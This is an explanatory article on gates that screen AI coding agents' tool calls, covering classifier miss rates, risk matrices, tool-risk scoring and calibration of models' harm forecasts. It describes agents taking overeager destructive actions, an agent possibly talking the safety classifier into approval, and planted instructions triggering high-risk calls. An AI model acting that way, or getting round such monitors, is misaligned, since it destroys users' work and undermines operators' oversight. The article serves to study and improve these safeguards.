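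Anthropic has not published a newer result for the 52 cases. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a different test, its study of 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the system it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The miss rates of 11% and 7% in these tests don't show whether fewer overeager actions now get through, because the cases were different from the 52 that produced the 17% miss rate.

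### Why the gate does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote and the results its tools returned. Anthropic is concerned that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by asserting that something it is about to delete is "definitely agent-owned". Removing the tool results keeps out instructions planted in a file or web page.

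The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. Given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

These tests are weak evidence about the agent's prose in particular. Anthropic gives no figures for either version, and each of the 52 cases moves the miss rate by about two percentage points. The first alternative added both the agent's messages and the tool results, so either could have caused the decline.

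A drawback of the restriction is that if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from a more trustworthy source. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now shows the classifier the current state of the repository.

The danger is in letting the agent that proposes an action also supply the account of it. This is not an argument against prose forecasts from an independent model. SafePred's world model, for example, writes its own account of what an action will do, and the second stage of auto mode also reasons in words before it decides.

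### How a risk matrix reverses a ranking

Auto mode gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but organizations that need to rank hazards often use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argued that such tables can mislead badly enough to be "worse than useless".

The smallest possible matrix is enough to show why. Let probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and split each at 0.5.

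| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected loss. A hazard with probability and severity both at 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.0001, and one with both at 0.49 has about 0.24, yet both are "low". Cox calls this range compression. The table also has poor resolution. If hazards are spread evenly over it, three pairs in eight get the same rating. Only comparisons between a low hazard and a high one are certain to be right, and these make up one pair in eight. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

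Reversed rankings are a more serious problem. Suppose more likely hazards are milder, with severity equal to 0.75 minus probability.

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The hazard at (0.1, 0.65) is "medium" with an expected loss of 0.065, while the one at (0.3, 0.45) is "low" with an expected loss of 0.135, about twice as much. The expected loss for these hazards is *p*(0.75 − *p*), which is above 0.125 when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5 and below 0.125 outside that range. The matrix rates a hazard "low" exactly when *p* is in that range, so it gets every comparison between a low hazard and a medium one backwards, which is worse than choosing at random.

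*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a real matrix from a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall into the highest frequency category. The matrix rates the small spill, which has negligible severity, as "medium" and the large one as "high". But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

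Cox's last objection is that the inputs are ambiguous. One person can call a 15% chance of losing work "unlikely" while another calls it "possible", and severity is even harder to categorize when the consequences are uncertain. Two people may therefore give the same hazard opposite ratings.

A finer grid reduces these errors but can't remove them. On a graph of probability against severity, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward curve, which the horizontal and vertical edges of a matrix's cells can't follow. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the minimum requirement that Cox kept, which is that every hazard in the top category should have a higher expected loss than every hazard in the bottom one. No cell in the lowest-probability row can therefore be in the top category, however severe the harm, because that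 row includes probabilities close to zero.

With two further conditions, Cox proves that a three-by-three matrix with three ratings can have only one layout. The whole bottom row and left column are low, the top right cell is high, and the other three are medium. If the axes are split into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is then "low". Few operators would accept that rating for an agent with access to a company's database. Most would probably rate any chance of destroying the database as "high", however small. That may be a sensible policy, but it bans a type of outcome instead of ranking risks by expected loss.

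### Matrices in use

The oil industry uses risk matrices heavily, and several of its standards recommend them. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarizes a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They searched an industry database and narrowed 527 papers to 30 that recommended matrices as a best practice and included a worked example. Most of the papers they examined assigned colors inconsistently, so that some red cells (unacceptable risk) were less risky than some yellow ones. One matrix of the kind they describe puts every loss above $20 million in its top category, so a $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, would get the same label as a loss just over $20 million.

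Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that the ranking of hazards can depend on whether high or low scores mean greater risk. Five of the 30 papers gave the worst hazards the lowest scores, and the rest gave them the highest. Suppose a company ranks hazards by multiplying two scores from 1 to 5. If 5 is the worst, a hazard scored 4 and 2 gets 8, and one scored 3 and 3 gets 9, so the second is more urgent. If 1 is the worst, the first hazard is scored 2 and 4, and the second is still scored 3 and 3. The products are still 8 and 9, but the lower one now means greater risk, so the first hazard is more urgent.

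In another test, changing the width of the categories also changed the ranking. This did not happen when higher scores meant worse consequences, the scoring used in most of the 30 papers, so the problem may be less common in practice than the test suggests. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they also could not calculate how far the matrices distorted the risks, because none of the 30 papers contained enough figures.

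Weather services have had similar problems with risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) points to perverse warnings and a lack of objective ways to check warnings afterwards. A gate that labels actions "medium" would also be impossible to check objectively unless the label defined how often such actions should turn out badly.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether people can read these tables. They modelled theirs on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods, which has five likelihood categories, each about five times as likely as the one before. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph, and answered 18 questions comparing risks. The average score was 7.60 with the standard matrix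 and 7.21 with the paragraph, but the difference was not statistically significant. A matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better, at 7.75, and its advantage over the paragraph was statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Some people saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which match the real fivefold steps. The fivefold labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. This effect remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels off the axis. Replacing the paragraph with a standard matrix raised the average only from 8.57 to 9.11. Most of the improvement came from labels that showed how much worse each level was. The paragraphs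 stated only the likelihood and impact of each risk, so the experiment did not test prose that explains how a harm would happen.

### What defenders of matrices reply

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's points but thinks they matter less in practice. A matrix gives people in a workshop something to argue about, and the discussion can be more useful than the rating. The matrix is meant to give only a rough order of priority, since someone has to deal with a top-ten risk whether it is third or fourth. Talbot, who helped build software for making risk matrices, also insists on describing each risk precisely. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean that an employee posted the wrong file or that a competitor stole it, and these need separate ratings.

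Talbot acknowledges that the ratings are rough, and gives five invented risks that are all rated "medium" though their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. Another risk is rated "high" with an expected loss of $90,000.

Talbot's main reply is that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation. In another article, he compares the critics' analyses to laboratory studies of a drug's lethal dose, which don't reflect how people use the drug. This reply works for a committee, which can notice that a rating looks wrong, but it is much less help to an automatic gate. If the software allows every "low" action and blocks every "high" one, it is using the categories in isolation, and nobody discusses the rating before the command runs.

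The mathematical reply is stronger. Cox's worst case depends on how probability and severity are related. In the two-by-two matrix, suppose instead that they are independent and that all values are equally likely. A low hazard's expected loss is then *uv*/4, where *u* and *v* are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a medium hazard's is (1 + *w*)*z*/4, where *w* and *z* are too. The medium hazard has the smaller loss with probability

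E[*uv*] · E[1 / (1 + *w*)] = (1/4) · ln 2 ≈ 0.17.

The matrix therefore ranks 83% of low–medium pairs correctly, compared with none when severity was 0.75 minus probability. Criticism that shows only the second case makes matrices look worse than they usually are.

Agents' actions probably resemble Cox's bad case more than the independent one, though nobody seems to have measured this. Small mishaps, such as a failed installation or an overwritten scratch file, are common and do little harm, while destroying a production database is rare and very harmful. A developer using a matrix in a gate should at least check whether recorded actions show this pattern before trusting the matrix's ranking.

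### A tool gate that scores risk as 0, 1 and 4

Some agent designs also attach numbers to categories. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a system that acts slightly earlier than the other gates. It decides which tools the agent can see at each step, rather than checking a proposed tool call, so the agent can't call a dangerous tool before it is needed.

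Each tool has a risk level. Tools that only read are low, those that make reversible changes to the user's data are medium, and those that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to move money are high. The system uses these levels in two ways. First, it hides every medium or high tool until a required fact is on record. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the recipient has been confirmed. Second, when several sequences of tools could complete the task, it picks the one with the lowest total of

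number of steps + λ × sum of the risk scores.

Low, medium and high score 0, 1 and 4, and λ, which sets how much risk counts against extra steps, is 2 by default.

Iyer and Babu write that the exact value of 4 is not important, as long as the levels stay in order and have a "super-linear gap", meaning that high scores more than twice as much as medium. They say they chose 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high step worse than two medium ones, but 3 would also do that. They report the same results with 3 or 5 if λ changes to compensate.

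The claim is trivially true for hiding tools, because that part of the system never uses the scores. It treats medium and high risk alike and checks only whether the required fact is present. The safety results come from this part. The system exposed no tool without authorization at any value of λ tested. In tests with seven language models, an earlier method without the authorization rule let planted instructions trigger a high-risk call in 25% of trials, while the new system allowed none. The 25% reflects the benchmark's design, since 20 of its 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut.

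For choosing a route, the claim holds when one option contains no risky steps. The total for a route of low steps is its length, so only the product of λ and the high score affects the choice, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. The claim fails when the choice is between medium steps and a high one. The table compares one high step with three medium steps, with λ and the high score offsetting each other so that their product stays at 8.

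| Score for "high" | λ | One high step | Three medium steps | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 9 | 11 | High |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 5 | 1.6 | 9 | 7.8 | Medium |

All three scores have the right order and a super-linear gap, but 3 and 5 lead to opposite choices. Changing λ to suit the high score also changes the penalty on every medium step. The benchmark may contain no tasks where this matters. The scores in effect set how many reversible actions an operator would accept to avoid an irreversible one, and the paper gives no evidence that four is the right number. Krisper objects more generally that categories have only an order, so adding or multiplying their scores is undefined.

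Cox's argument also applies to well-chosen scores, which can't recover the information the labels leave out. Suppose that each of two steps labeled "medium" has a 5% chance of causing $200 of damage, and that sending one email, labeled "high", has a 0.1% chance of causing $2,000. The medium route has an expected loss of $20 and the email only $2. At the default settings, the medium route scores 6 and the email 9, so the system picks the route with ten times the expected loss. Lowering the score for "high" would correct this case but cause errors elsewhere, since the same label covers transferring the company's savings.

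Assigning the labels also took judgement. For instance, two annotators disagreed about a tool for changing calendar events, which could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu settled such disputes by taking the higher level, reasoning that too high a label only adds an authorization check. But it also makes any route through the tool look worse, so the agent may choose a riskier one.

### Bans need no probability, but trade-offs do

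Auto mode's settings, as Anthropic documents them, separate bans from rules that the user can waive. A "deny" permission matches the text of a tool call and blocks it before the classifier sees it. A "hard deny" rule describes, in ordinary language, actions that the classifier must block even if the user asks for them. The built-in hard deny rule covers sending data outside the trusted environment. A "soft deny" rule covers destructive actions that may be legitimate, and the user can waive it by specifically requesting the action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

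A gate can enforce a ban by identifying the kind of action, without estimating how likely harm is. Bans therefore suit losses too large to assign a value to and harms too rare to calibrate a threshold for.

Banned actions can still go unrecognized, so bans have miss rates too. In the March figures, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks got past auto mode even though its rules prohibited leaks of that kind. Rules that match text are more predictable but much narrower. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push written in another way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's instructions for the agent. An automated count suggested that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and human annotators' labels supported a considerably lower figure. For instance,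 no permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets", because permission patterns don't inspect the contents of files. Most bans therefore still depend on how a language model interprets them.

A ban with exceptions is also only as reliable as the conditions for lifting it. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, an agent establishes approval to delete a file by reading it. They specify that approvals must come from verified information or an explicit act by the user, but a developer who copied the benchmark's rule literally would let an agent delete any file it had read. Auto mode's soft rules have a similar weakness, because an exception added by one developer can override a soft rule set by the organization. Anthropic tells administrators to use "deny" permissions for actions that must never run.

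Most of an agent's risky actions should not be banned outright. Force-pushing is routine on a branch that only one person uses and destructive on a shared one, and a blanket ban would make the agent useless for ordinary work. The soft rules leave that trade-off to the user, who may know whose branch it is. When the user has said nothing specific, the gate has to weigh the risk of destroying a colleague's work against the delay of stopping to ask. A forecast of a 15% chance of losing $4,000 of work gives it the probability and size of the loss, provided the 15% is accurate, whereas the label "high" gives it neither.

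## Are language models' stated probabilities calibrated?

A language model will give a probability for almost anything, such as 15% for the branch deletion, but knowing whether to believe the figure is harder. Without special training, most models express more confidence in their answers than their accuracy justifies. Training can correct most of this overconfidence on familiar kinds of question and some of it on new ones. But nearly all the evidence concerns whether an answer is right or a task will succeed, whereas a gate needs the probability that an action will cause harm.

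### Three signals of confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish token probabilities, verbalized confidence and behaviour.

Token probabilities are the probabilities that a model assigns, at each point in its writing, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Suppose a gate uses a model to check whether a command will destroy work that someone needs, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6. Software can rescale the two so that they add to 1, which gives a harm probability of 0.25.

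Verbalized confidence is a number the model states in its output, such as "15%". People also read behaviours such as hedging, expressing doubt and refusing to answer as signs of uncertainty, but these don't give a gate a number to compare with a threshold.

A model's stated confidence can disagree with its token probability. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six open-weight models judge whether pieces of text were harmful. For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated, but token probability was better at identifying wrong judgments. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence generally less reliable than token probability. Operators often have to use stated confidence because some commercial models don't provide token probabilities.

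### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a gate forecasts the probability that each of ten actions will do harm. It gives five of them 0.2, and one of those does harm. It gives the other five 0.8, and three of those do harm.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts similar forecasts into groups and compares each group's average forecast with the share of harmful actions in it. The first group has no gap, since both figures are 20%. In the second, the forecast is 0.8 and the share is 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives

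ECE = (5/10) × 0 + (5/10) × 0.2 = 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0:

(1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22.

Lower is better for both. The table compares this forecaster with a corrected version and with one that always states the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful (four in ten). The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a harmful action gets a higher forecast than a harmless one, with ties counted as half.

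| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The forecaster that always gives 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, like the earlier one that gave every action 0.01. Its Brier score is the worst of the three because the Brier score also rewards telling actions apart. A forecaster that always gives the base rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is a useful benchmark for other forecasters.

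Rare harms make scores on both measures look better than they should, as they do with accuracy. If 1% of actions are harmful, a model that always answers 0% has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.01, which is better than most published results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that standard calibration metrics will miss actions a model takes only very rarely.

### Early results and what replaced them

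Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions paired with confidence levels that reflected how often the model got such questions right (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022). Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues point out in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) that a model trained this way can't be better calibrated than the levels in its training examples. More recent training methods reward accurate forecasts directly.

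*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used token probabilities to measure confidence. A model answered a question and then labelled its own answer true or false, and the probability it assigned to "true" served as its confidence. This method suited models trained only to predict text, which were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

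OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that training on human preferences made the model's calibration worse. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe a possible cause that Leng and colleagues identified in 2024. The standard reward models that stand in for human raters during this training gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence. Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

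Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the probabilities preference-trained models state in their answers could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. They also tried asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one reduced calibration error on two sets of questions but raised it on a third.

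In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Newer models still do this. In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

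Both models have successors that may be better calibrated, but their developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. An operator who wants a calibrated model for a gate therefore has to measure calibration independently.

### Why an honest forecast gets the best score

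Most of the newer training methods use a proper scoring rule, as Band and colleagues did to train calibrated prose. The Brier score is also such a rule, so a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting the true probability. Suppose the branch deletion has a probability *p* of destroying work that someone needs, and the forecaster reports *q*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

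The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. When *p* is 0.15, an honest report of 0.15 has an average penalty of 0.1275. Reporting 0 raises the penalty to 0.15, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

Some natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast *q* and the outcome, its expected value for a 15% risk would be 0.15 + 0.7*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 0, so a forecaster would do best by reporting the risk as impossible.

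*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the Brier score in a different way, by averaging the model's reward over users with every possible tolerance for wrong answers. The same reasoning applies to gates, with operators whose thresholds *t* span 0 to 1. If each operator assigns a loss of *t* to a needless block and 1 − *t* to a harm, the threshold that minimizes expected loss, B/(B + L), is exactly *t*.

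If the action turns out to be harmful, the operators who allowed it are those with thresholds above *q*. Their costs add up to

∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *q*)²/2.

If the action turns out to be harmless, operators with thresholds below *q* have blocked it needlessly, and their losses add up to *q*²/2. Each result is half the Brier penalty. The Brier score therefore measures the average loss from a forecast when thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

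Real gates may have thresholds close to 0.05%, where errors barely affect the Brier score. Reporting 5% for a risk of 0.05% adds about 0.0025 to the average penalty, the same as reporting 50% for a risk of 45%. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces the logarithmic score. That score penalizes overstating the 0.05% risk about ten times as heavily as overstating the 45% risk, so it is better for training a forecaster of rare harms.

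### Training models with these scores

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason, answer a question and state its confidence. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². That increases with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

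The logarithmic score doesn't work in this design. An honest forecast of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but avoid this problem by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence. A gate that forecasts the results of another model's action doesn't choose an answer, so it could train on either score.

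The table shows results from Damani and colleagues (Qwen2.5-7B) and from Wu and colleagues (Qwen3-4B). The baseline is ordinary training for correct answers in the first two rows and the original model in the last two. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how forecasts are grouped.

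| Model and test | ECE without | ECE with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (same task as training) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard competition mathematics | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

HotpotQA asks questions that require combining facts from several passages. Damani and colleagues removed some of the relevant passages, so the model had to detect when information was missing. Calibration training barely reduced accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training). The calibration-trained model had an ECE of only 0.03, partly because it learned the base rate. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for always stating 62% (lower is better).

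Calibration only partly carried over to new kinds of question. Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics alone, and its ranking of right and wrong answers also improved on SimpleQA. They conclude that models can learn calibration separately from knowledge. But the model got only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its ECE was 0.46, which means its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%. GPT-5, tested for comparison without this training, had an ECE of 0.10. The ranking transferred much better than the stated probabilities, which an expected-cost gate uses in its calculation.

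Wu and colleagues also tested reading confidence from a separate network that predicts the reward during training. This method had the lowest calibration error on the competition mathematics, at 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67. An operator therefore can't pick a method by its results on the training task.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35, on trivia questions. They report that its calibration improved and that the improvement carried over to unseen tasks. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse a scale for small probabilities.

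### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent's forecast of whether it will complete a task is a little closer to what a gate needs, because it is about the results of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports tests in which agents stated, at every step, the probability that they would eventually succeed. It compares these forecasts with ones calculated by a simple formula from the number of steps taken so far.

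In ALFWorld, a simulated household where runs lasted up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had a calibration error of 0.209 and an AUROC of 0.533. Forecasts based on the step count were far better, with a calibration error of 0.021 and an AUROC of 0.755, because failing runs tend to last longer. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.293, which means its forecasts of success were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

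Recalibrating the Llama agent's forecasts made them calibrated but useless. Their calibration error fell to 0.000 only because recalibration had moved them to the base rate of 11%. Their AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of HotpotQA questions correctly by searching for information, but it was overconfident at every step. Its calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model, on the same questions. Its forecasts still ranked successful runs above failed ones better than the step count did, so the value of stated confidence seems to depend on the agent and the task.

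Errors can also change direction during a run. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were about 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all steps cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Checking calibration separately for early and late steps would be safer, because an operator who looked only at the overall figure would think the problem was solved.

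In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld with rewards for forecasts that matched how each attempt ended. Four versions of the reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Successful attempts accounted for 5.7% of steps, so always stating 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, the same as the worst score among the four trained agents.

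The training did improve ranking. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent did not become less successful. But the agent had mainly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail. Hathidara found no detectable improvement when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. A gate with the same limitation might learn that deleting branches is generally risky without learning to identify which deletion will destroy something.

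In a second simulated environment, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones during the first few steps. But Hathidara had retrained it in that environment, so the result doesn't show that the skill transfers.

### From right answers to harm

An agent can be 99% sure, and correct, that its command will delete the 14 branches, and the deletion can still destroy a colleague's work. Conversely, most failures, such as a wrong trivia answer or a failed installation, harm nobody. The probability of harm depends on the probability of success as follows:

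P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) + P(success) × P(harm given success).

Suppose an action fails 10% of the time, 1% of failures do harm, and 0.1% of successes do harm. The probability of harm is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.19%. An agent that is perfectly calibrated about its own success provides only the 10% failure rate. The other two figures depend on factors such as who else uses the server. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that introspection can't reveal the uncertainty that comes from tools and a changing environment.

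Content moderation provides the most direct evidence on judgments of harm. Hu's test used about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. For the six general-purpose models, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 with token probabilities and from 0.04 to 0.19 with stated confidence. Among these models, OLMo-2-7B had the best-calibrated stated confidence, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. With token probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items as harmful.

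Specialized moderation models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Hu found four of them better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but an earlier audit of nine such models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found overconfidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of the best classifiers of harmful text, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than a model built in a different way. The most accurate moderation model therefore may not give usable probabilities.

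Hu corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every forecast by one number, the temperature. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 depending on the model. At 2.7, a forecast of 99.9% becomes 93%, and at 9.0 it becomes 68%. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

The corrected numbers are valid only where harm is as common as it was in the test. About half of Hu's items were harmful, as in CORA's training data. Where only 1% of items are harmful, a corrected probability of 90% would correspond to a true chance of about 8%. An operator who applied a correction from a balanced benchmark there would overestimate almost every risk.

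A moderation model also has an easier task than a gate, because it classifies text that it is given in full, under a policy that defines what counts as harmful. A gate has to forecast events on systems that it can only partly observe.

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that uses a recalibrated risk probability. Recalibration reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of about six and a half, to 0.013. However, the probability comes from a small statistical model, not a language model, based on nine features of the agent's plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. The researchers fitted and tested this model on synthetic plans generated from nine templates and labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The probability is therefore the chance that a plan of this type is labeled "unsafe", and there is no evidence that it matches how often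 real actions do damage.

Even this gate relies mostly on written rules. It uses the probability mainly to choose between blocking a plan and asking the user when the plan breaks exactly one critical rule. Adding the probability and an inspection of the plan's inputs raised the share of cases with the right response from 37% to 64%, but didn't improve the basic detection of unsafe plans on that test.

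Some gates use numbers that merely look like probabilities. *FinHarness* (2026), which checks agents that work in finance, uses hand-assigned values, such as 0.85 for a dangerous input and 0.40 for a large amount of money. It takes the highest value from several such checks as the risk of a tool call.

None of these studies asked a language model how likely an agent's action was to cause harm and compared its answers with what happened. The results on questions and tasks make it likely that untrained models would be badly calibrated about harm too, but they don't show in which direction. Overconfidence that an action is safe would make the forecasts too low, while a tendency to flag everything, like Llama-3.1-8B's, would make them too high. Until someone runs that comparison, an operator should treat a stated harm probability as a risk score.

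### Steps of 5% and a threshold of 0.05%

A gate with a threshold of 0.05% needs forecasts that distinguish one chance in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Models rarely make such fine distinctions. When Dai and Wang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 of the 101 values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Before training, Hathidara's agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check.

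On that scale, a threshold of 0.05% lies between the two lowest answers. Applied literally, it would allow an action only if the model answered 0 and would block one rated at 1%, so the gate could not be used to compare small risks.

Changing the scale didn't make the models more precise. They kept to round numbers even on unusual ranges, such as 0 to 73. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, their answers stayed near the top. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on a scale of 0 to 20, where each step is 5 percentage points, or 100 times the threshold. Dai and Wang tested only scales with equal steps, so a scale that moves in factors of ten (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on) might work better for rare harms.

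Software can also recover finer numbers from the token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model would write "0" with probability 0.99 and "5" with probability 0.01, the average is 0.05%. This removes the rounding, but the method was designed for ordinary classification, and a figure that small may be only weakly related to how often harm occurs.

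The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also gave it a few principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) on questions about obscure facts was 0.104, compared with 0.172 when they asked only for an answer and a confidence. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests of an untrained Llama model on trivia, asking for several candidate answers with probabilities cut the ECE from 0.35 to 0.16. A similar request had made GPT-4's calibration worse on the same set of questions.

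The gain from announcing payoffs is hard to use in an expected-cost gate, which has to keep probabilities separate from losses. If the prompt mentions how large the loss from a harm would be, the stated probability may already reflect that loss, and multiplying the two would count the loss twice. A gate should probably ask for the probability without mentioning the loss, then multiply them in software.

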